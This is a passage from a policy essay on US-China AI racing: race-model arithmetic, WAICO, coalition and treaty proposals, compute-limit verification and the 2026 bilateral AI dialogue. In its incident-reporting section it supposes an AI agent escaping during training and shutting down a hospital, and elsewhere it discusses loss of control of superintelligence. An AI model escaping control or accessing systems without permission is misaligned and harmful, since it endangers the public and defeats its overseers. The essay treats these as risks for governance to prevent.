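Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of this kind of race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability, *c*, then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

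A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

In a race between two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level *s*. The follower can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, so its expected payoff from winning is just under *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is its enmity toward the leader. The follower therefore holds back as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader can choose a safety level as high as Δ/*e* without prompting the follower to compete, or full safety if its lead is at least as large as the follower's enmity.

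With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. If enmity rises to 1, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. With a lead of 0.5 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can take every precaution and the risk is zero.

Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams and extra enmity can both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. To their surprise, information about capabilities also increases it. Suppose two teams with maximum enmity are equally likely to have any capability from 0 to 1. The average risk is 50% if neither team knows either capability and 67% if both teams know both. The risk is higher in the second case because teams that discover they are nearly level cut their precautions drastically. Published estimates of China's lag could have the same effect if they showed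 the gap closing.

Under the same formula, export controls reduce the risk if they multiply the lead by more than they multiply China's enmity. If they triple the lead from 0.1 to 0.3 and double the enmity from 0.5 to 1, the risk falls from 80% to 70%. If the enmity still doubles but the lead rises only to 0.15, the risk rises to 85%. The calculation doesn't include American hostility to China, because the leader has to cut its precautions in response to how much China fears losing.

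### When allied teams merge

Belfield and Aschenbrenner both propose combining allied frontier projects into one. A merger helps by removing a competitor, but a single Western project might frighten China more. Suppose American lab A has a capability of 0.9, American lab B 0.8 and a Chinese lab 0.5, and that every team has an enmity of 0.5. Assume conservatively that if A and B merge, the new team is only as capable as A.

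| Situation | Lead over the nearest rival | That rival's enmity | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B compete | 0.1 | 0.5 | 80% |
| A and B merge, and China is no more hostile | 0.4 | 0.5 | 20% |
| A and B merge, and China's hostility reaches the maximum | 0.4 | 1 | 60% |

Even with maximum enmity, the merger reduces the risk, because lab B was the closest competitor. If the Chinese lab instead has lab B's capability of 0.8, and lab B has the Chinese lab's, the merger no longer changes the lead. If the merger then doubles China's enmity, the risk rises from 80% to 90%.

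American companies are now each other's closest rivals, so merging them might make the race safer. But most of the proposed coalitions would not do that. Amodei's plan and Pax Silica would leave OpenAI, Google and Anthropic competing as before, and Leicht's joint lab would add another competitor. These proposals could reduce the danger only by holding China back, and could increase it if they mainly made China more hostile.

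The model also assumes that a leader uses all of any extra lead to improve safety. It treats the race as a single contest with fixed capabilities, so it can't represent how China could lose access to chips this year and make its own in 2030.

### Tegmark's objection to the entente

Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, thinks nobody would win the race. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), a reply to Amodei's entente proposal, he argues that researchers are nowhere near knowing how to control AI that outperforms people at almost everything, so the country that builds it first will be the first to lose control of it.

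He wants both countries to develop "tool AI" instead, meaning useful systems that people can keep under control. Each government would set safety standards for its own companies, as it does for medicines and aircraft. Neither would need to trust the other at first, since each would be protecting itself. Once both had standards, they would have a shared interest in getting other countries to adopt them.

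The best reply is that more time might make control achievable. Amodei claims only that careful developers have a fair chance of keeping control and would use a lead to improve it. Tegmark is right to call the race suicidal if that chance is 5% however long they work, but a year's lead is extremely valuable if it would raise the chance from 50% to 80%. No one can currently measure the chance or how much another year would improve it.

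Tegmark's own plan also depends on Beijing sharing his pessimism about controlling AI. He expects the Communist Party to refuse to risk its power on a machine it can't control, which is plausible. But if the party feared American military superiority more than its own AI, it might take that risk.

His argument is stronger against accelerating AI at home than against denying chips to China. The Netherlands could keep restricting ASML's sales while Washington limited American companies to tool AI, which would leave fewer chips for anyone to race with.

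### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper from around the turn of 2025, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. People who want the United States to race tend to assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If they are right, China has a motive to sabotage or attack the American project before it succeeds. Each side would also cut its safety work to stay ahead. The winning government could become too powerful for its own courts and voters to restrain.

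Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers joint restraint to winning but races if it expects the other to. Suppose joint restraint is worth 10 to each country, racing alone 6, both racing 3, and holding back while the other races 0. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, it expects 10*p* from restraint and 6*p* + 3(1 − *p*) from racing. Restraint is better if *p* is above 3/7, or about 43%. A coalition that looked to China like preparation to race could lower China's estimate of *p* below 43%, and China would then race even though it preferred joint restraint.

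The conclusion depends on what governments believe about the danger. An official who thinks loss of control is unlikely might prefer winning alone to joint restraint. The two countries would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the other does, so more trust would not help. Katzke and Futerman can answer that such an official is mistaken, but governments also act on mistaken beliefs.

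Supporters of export controls can also reply that a country short of chips will find it harder to run a large secret project. The controls could therefore make Washington more confident that China was holding back, but Beijing less confident that the United States was.

### China's own organisation

China has recruited its own partners through the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* reports 10 African and 12 Asian signatories, and others including Russia, Serbia and Brazil.

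Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By 12 August, Foreign Minister Wang Yi was citing 38 founding states. The 38th is hard to identify because *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, names only 37. The Russian business site Klerk.ru still gave the total as 38 in late November, so the early growth seems to have stopped.

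Most signatories have not yet completed the legal steps. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first of the 38 signatories to approve it. Russia's government accepted it later that month. Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the date when both the Russian decree and the agreement took effect, but it may have mistaken the decree's date for the agreement's.

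No G7 or EU state has signed on to WAICO, but Kazakhstan is not the only country in both camps. Kenya is a founding member of both WAICO and the International Network that tests models with Britain and Japan. Anna Sytnik, a Russian expert on the BRICS group of emerging economies, notes in Kommersant's *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026) that seven of the group's 11 members signed. India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did not. Bangladesh chose to be an observer, and Singapore, a Pax Silica member, was still considering its invitation.

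Pax Silica, Washington's supply-chain coalition, can't have prompted WAICO, because Li proposed WAICO five months before the coalition existed. The chip controls may have contributed, since China published the Global AI Governance Initiative, WAICO's forerunner, a year after the controls began. But China had wanted to write international rules for AI before the controls, and would probably have looked for partners anyway.

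### One country, one vote

WAICO's council makes decisions, and its secretariat carries them out. Each member has one vote. The council tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by a two-thirds majority, or 26 votes if all 38 states take part. China could therefore lose a vote, which makes WAICO formally more equal than Pax Silica, where nobody votes. The agreement covers only civilian AI and provides for consultation when members disagree, but not for compulsory arbitration.

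Sytnik points out that equal votes don't give members equal influence over what the council votes on. The agreement has no fixed rotation of posts between regions and no permanent body of independent scientists, even though WAICO plans to help coordinate technical standards. WAICO can accept voluntary donations from states, companies and individuals, with no limit on one donor's share and no compulsory public register. If China paid for most projects, a small member would hesitate to vote against it.

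WAICO's political doctrine is digital sovereignty. The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* quotes a paper that China released at the United Nations on 23 July, saying that states have "the right to independently choose" how they develop digital technology. European governments use the term mostly to mean control over their own infrastructure and data, but China also uses it to mean that other governments should not interfere. A government that used AI to track its critics could join WAICO without changing anything, while Amodei's coalition would exclude it.

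*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026), a draft written mostly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, compares the proposed body with 14 other AI institutions and agreements. It scores each one's emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracts its emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO scored +2, the International Network −1, the G7's Hiroshima process −1.5 and the EU's AI Act −2. The draft found no working organisation that was open to any state, had no test of political values and put development first. The scores are judgements about official texts, and WAICO's is based on statements made before the agreement was signed, so it reflects how the organisation was promoted more than how it acts.

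### What members get

WAICO's three priorities are training and access to AI, matching countries that need technology with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work on AI. The state newspaper Global Times lists what China has promised developing countries: 5,000 training places over five years, AI centres run with regional bodies such as the African Union, and a weather-warning system called MAZU for 30 countries. The training offer is small. If all the places went to WAICO's other 37 signatories, each would get an average of about 27 a year.

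Free models are worth more to most of them. The Next Web reports that developers downloaded Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models more than three billion times in six months, compared with 418 million in 2026 for Google's Gemma and 227 million for Meta's Llama. Automated systems download the same files repeatedly, so these aren't user counts, but the difference is too large to dismiss. American export controls can't stop a ministry in Lusaka from using a model it already runs on its own computers.

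China is also seeking partners in testing. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a government-backed research academy launched an initiative in Geneva in July to pool methods for evaluating models. It also reports that in the UN's consultations on AI, only governments ranked building national capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. WAICO's offer matches the governments' preference much better than a testing network does.

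A country can join WAICO without siding with Beijing. The Rio Times' *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* interprets Brazil's signature as a hedge, since Brazil is also writing an AI law modelled on the EU's. SESEC is unsure whether WAICO will allow real diversity or lead its members to adopt Chinese standards in practice. If a country trains its officials in Shanghai and runs its services on Qwen, Chinese standards could become its default without any vote in the council.

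In November 2026 China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join Waico (UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*). Beijing has very little to lose by asking. If Washington refuses, China can keep contrasting its open organisation with an American coalition that excludes it, and if Washington accepts, the United States will have only one of 39 votes.

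## Can a coalition of democracies manage AI risks without China?

A coalition of democracies could make its own companies' models safer, and those companies build the most capable models in the world. But the coalition could not inspect a Chinese lab or force it to withdraw a dangerous model. The US and China resumed official talks on AI in September 2026, after an earlier attempt in 2024, but they have yet to announce anything either side could check.

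### Ryan's objection to a closed group

Jordan Ryan, a former United Nations official, agrees with Amodei that governments should be able to block dangerous models, but he objects to leaving international governance to a club of democracies. A pathogen designed with an AI model would infect people whether or not their governments belonged to the club. Ryan also argues that members could verify safety only where they already trust each other, and that outsiders have little reason to follow rules they didn't help write.

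He is right about borders, but a coalition could still reduce the risk. In an invented example, the members' models have a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and Chinese models have a 1% chance. If the coalition's tests prevented three-quarters of the catastrophes from members' models, the total risk would fall from about 5% to about 2%. Half of the remaining risk would come from China, and that part would grow as Chinese models improved.

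Democracies can verify more than Ryan acknowledges. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, so any safety institute can download and test them, as the American testing centre did with DeepSeek's in 2025. However, an institute can't download a model that a company uses only internally, and Beijing may restrict foreign access to China's best models.

Ryan's argument about consent is partly moral. He thinks democracies undermine their own authority when they exclude other countries from writing the rules. Amodei's essay mentions developing countries once, as recipients of benefits, although many are badly exposed because their hospitals have few spare beds and their cyber defences are weak. Ryan's argument is weaker as a prediction about who will comply, because some small groups have got most of the world to adopt their rules.

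### Starting small and widening later

In 1989, the G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force to write rules against money laundering. It started with 16 members, and more than 200 jurisdictions have since committed to its standards. Many had no part in writing them, but foreign banks are wary of countries that the task force lists as high-risk. China joined the task force in 2007.

This is the best precedent for Amodei's approach. A few governments that trust each other could agree on compulsory tests within a year or two, while a treaty open to every country might take ten, and frontier models will keep advancing in the meantime. Other states could join once the rules had been shown to work, as Amodei hopes.

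But the task force never tried to weaken China's banks, whereas Amodei's coalition would deny China chips and seek military superiority over it. Beijing would more likely wait until it could make its own chips than join a group whose founders had worked to keep it behind. A coalition that hoped to include China later would have to separate its safety rules from its chip controls and publish its requirements for new members.

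A small group can also include a rival from the start. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began meeting in London in 1975 with seven members, including the Soviet Union. It has since grown to 48, including China, which joined in 2004. The founders needed the states that could sell dangerous nuclear equipment, whatever their form of government. A group of AI states chosen on the same principle could be just as small, but it would have to include China.

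### NATO, the treaty and the inspectors

Ryan points out that in the nuclear age countries built institutions that included their rivals as well as alliances against them. NATO dates from 1949, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) from 1957 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty from 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union led the drafting of the treaty while each had missiles aimed at the other.

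The Soviet Union particularly wanted to stop West Germany from getting a nuclear bomb, while the United States wanted to keep its own nuclear weapons on allied soil in Europe. The negotiators of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons or control of them, which the United States interpreted as allowing its weapons to stay. American protection also made it easier for West Germany to go without a bomb. The alliance and the treaty supported each other, which is good evidence that democracies can coordinate against China and still negotiate with it.

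The nuclear record is less helpful on verification. IAEA inspectors mainly check states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers open only the civilian sites they choose to offer. The superpowers watched each other's missiles by satellite, and did not agree to regular inspections of missile sites until 1987. If an AI agency copied this arrangement, it would inspect Brazil and Norway thoroughly but see only what OpenAI and DeepSeek volunteered. Ryan wants visibility "where the risks actually sit", which would require stricter inspections than the nuclear precedent he cites.

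The nuclear non-proliferation system has also had failures. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until after the 1991 Gulf War, India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Still, President Kennedy feared in 1963 that between 15 and 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. An AI agreement with similar failures could still be worth having against misuse, because each additional supplier adds some risk. It would be much less useful against a superintelligence that one hidden project could build.

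### Why the bioweapons talks collapsed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a class of weapons but set up no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Anyone who doubts a Chinese promise on AI can cite this case, because including a rival in the treaty achieved little when nobody could check whether it complied.

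Governments spent most of the 1990s designing an inspection system. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, saying it would fail to catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The talks collapsed. Ryan raises this as the serious counter-argument to his position, and concludes that governments should start designing AI verification early because it is hard to design.

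The collapse of the talks weakens both sides of the argument. The leading democracy ended them against the wishes of many of its allies, so a coalition of democracies would not necessarily have done better. American AI companies would probably raise the same objection about trade secrets to an allied inspector as to a Chinese one, though less forcefully.

AI training should be easier to monitor than biological weapons production. A tank that grows vaccine can also grow anthrax, and the staff can clean it before an inspector arrives. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and many megawatts of power, which are hard to hide. Once a model exists, though, someone can copy it onto a few drives, and finding every copy would be at least as hard as finding every vial of a pathogen. Any inspection system would therefore have to focus on chips and training.

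### OpenAI's global body

In May 2026 OpenAI supported a global AI body that the United States would lead and China would join. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, describes a body that would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and vulnerabilities, and coordinate policy on high-risk uses of AI. Supporters hoped it would keep the two governments talking when relations were bad.

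The outline includes no inspectors, chip registry or penalties. The body could compare benchmark results from the American and Chinese governments, but it would have to trust each side to test its strongest model and report the real score, except with open-weight models, where either side could repeat the other's tests. The body could therefore help the two governments agree on what to measure, but it would do much less to limit what anyone builds.

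American leadership might make the plan acceptable in Washington, but China has just founded an AI organisation in Shanghai and has little reason to accept a secondary role in an American-led one. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the plan, because common rules would bind its Chinese competitors.

Ryan would go further and have the UN General Assembly begin work on verification before the next big advance in AI. The countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks would be central to setting the standards. Eventually, a body with authority beyond any one coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. The institution that Finland, Norway and their co-signatories proposed in September would not have that power. Ryan leaves the inspection method to arms-control specialists, so he explains who should have a say better than how inspectors would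 detect violations.

### A treaty led by Washington and Beijing

The most detailed inclusive plan comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They think current methods could produce a superintelligence that kills everyone. They estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would gain perhaps a couple of years. So they want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt.

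The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so nobody could legally train another model of that size, though people could keep using existing ones.

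To verify this, the coalition would first find the world's AI chips, using sales records, intelligence agencies, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections on demand. It would also track new chips from the few factories that make them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored sites. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later do some of the monitoring.

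Some arithmetic shows why they chose such a small number. An H100 working at half its top speed in a common low-precision format performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. A hidden cluster of that size would reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. Ten hidden clusters working together without losing speed would reach 10²⁴ in about ten weeks. A site with 200,000 such chips, as many as Colossus had in 2025, could reach it in under an hour and a half, so an annual visit there would be pointless.

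Better algorithms would get round the chip limits, because a developer could train a stronger model with the same number of operations. The draft therefore also bans some AI research, and would use interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. This is its weakest part, because a few researchers with a new idea need far less space and electricity than a data centre and so are harder to detect, and a Chinese researcher would take a great risk by reporting a state project to foreigners.

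Countries that refused to cooperate would face export controls, sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, the coalition would disrupt their superintelligence projects. The draft meets Ryan's demand for visibility much better than his demand for consent, because Washington and Beijing would initially control the executive council. Kenya or Brazil could join, but they would have no vote on the limits unless those two governments admitted them to the council.

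Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would give up the American lead, might expose secrets to inspectors and lacks political support. These drawbacks are acceptable to someone who shares their view of superintelligence, but someone who fears Chinese military power more would find it very hard to accept Chinese inspectors in Texas. Such people may consider the plan only after a disaster, and much of the verification equipment would already have to exist by then for the plan to work in time.

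### What rivals can safely tell each other

In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with coded locks, called permissive action links, so that a thief or rogue officer could not set one off. Locks on Soviet weapons would protect Americans too. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the idea in a public speech, but the codes and detailed designs stayed secret. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to maintain and improve their safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, and to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk war.

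Some AI safeguards could work the same way. The US Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024. The agency and Anthropic built filters that detect dangerous nuclear questions, and they are sharing the method with other companies through an industry group, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. American officials could explain to a Chinese developer how to build such a filter without revealing the classified knowledge used to make it. The developer's online service would then be less likely to help a terrorist, though users of an open-weight model could remove the filter.

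The comparison doesn't hold for other safeguards. Unlike a lock on a warhead, which doesn't make the weapon more powerful, a training method that makes an AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army. Rivals can share filters, shutdown procedures and laboratory security checks more easily than they can share training methods.

Test methods can also be shared in part. The two sides could agree on how many attempts to allow and how to calculate margins of error, and could practise on harmless tasks, while keeping their real questions about weapons private. They would be wise to withhold their scores too, because rivals who learn that they are nearly level may cut their precautions, as the race model predicts. Cyber tests are the hardest to share because they can double as instructions for an attack. Asia Society suggests that chemical, biological and nuclear misuse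 may be easier to start with, because neither government wants those abilities to spread to third parties.

Incident reports reveal less and might be the most urgent. If an American AI agent escaped during training and shut down a hospital in Chengdu, it would look like an American attack. A warning could include the time of the escape, a way to recognise the agent's traffic and a statement that nobody had ordered the attack, without disclosing the model's parameters or training method. Beijing might not believe the warning, but would be more likely to if earlier ones had been accurate.

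VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* collects suggestions for when to send such a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, would send one if an AI agent accessed computers in the other country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes research accidents from deliberate attacks, and says that anything affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

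Governments can use a hotline to share only what they know. Triolo says that each country first needs a domestic system that requires large AI companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise the US government might learn of an AI escape from the newspapers, at the same time as the Chinese government.

### Who would test models on the Chinese side

China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025, on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit. It is a network of existing institutions, though its representatives have called it China's version of a safety institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that its main purpose was to represent China abroad and that it did no model testing of its own. It listed an address and telephone number at Tsinghua University. Its leaders credibly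 claimed government support, but its exact relationship with the government was unclear.

Some members tested models in 2025, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a research academy under the industry ministry. They looked both for answers that might damage China's image and for dangers that worry other countries, such as advice on making harmful chemicals. Singer and colleagues could not always tell how good the tests were.

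By mid-2026 the association still did not test models, but Chinese institutions around it had done more work on the risks. In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for managing frontier risks. That September a national standards committee issued guidance that grades risks and covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. American officials can now compare a Chinese text with Western ones, but they still have no Chinese counterpart that can test a model and then block it.

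Asia Society finds a similar gap between expertise and authority in Washington. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation knows most about testing frontier models but can't stop a release. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new head after four days, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. An executive order that month set up classified cyber tests of new models and gave the government up to 30 days' early access, but participation is voluntary for companies.

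Even basic technical contact would be awkward. The United States put the Beijing Academy on its trade blacklist in 2025. Chinese researchers say they need access to American models to assess them properly, but officials in Washington can easily see this as an attempt to get the technology. Exchanging harmless practice tests first would avoid that problem, because each side could run them on its own models.

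### The dialogue since September 2026

US and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not outlast the Biden administration. Asia Society blames this mainly on a lack of officials with both technical knowledge and authority.

Presidents Trump and Xi revived the idea at their Beijing summit in May 2026. The first round of the new talks took place in the United States in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led that round. During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the governments formally agreed to establish a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, meet again in November and create a channel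 for reporting incidents (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)).

Bessent described a wider agenda in a November speech, saying he expected the US and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). That would be a notable change for the US government, which has largely stopped testing alongside its allies in the International Network.

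Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The two phrases could mean quite different things, since a ship's defences that automatically shoot down an incoming missile might violate the first but not the second.

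VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be hard because an inspector could find a drone's button for human approval but could not tell whether the operator would have time to think before pressing it.

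On 20 November Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, without giving details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). In Shenzhen he had said that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology. He may see no contradiction, since he would negotiate the guardrails with only one other leader. But his position leaves little room for the UN body that Ryan wants.

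The talks have not slowed the contest over chips. The summit came days after Washington restricted China's use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, and China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures. Bessent still says keeping an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September summit's modest results may be close to the most that relations currently allow, though he considers the talks useful for building confidence.

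The US and Chinese governments had confirmed the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese United Daily News report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). It is unclear whether the meeting went ahead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
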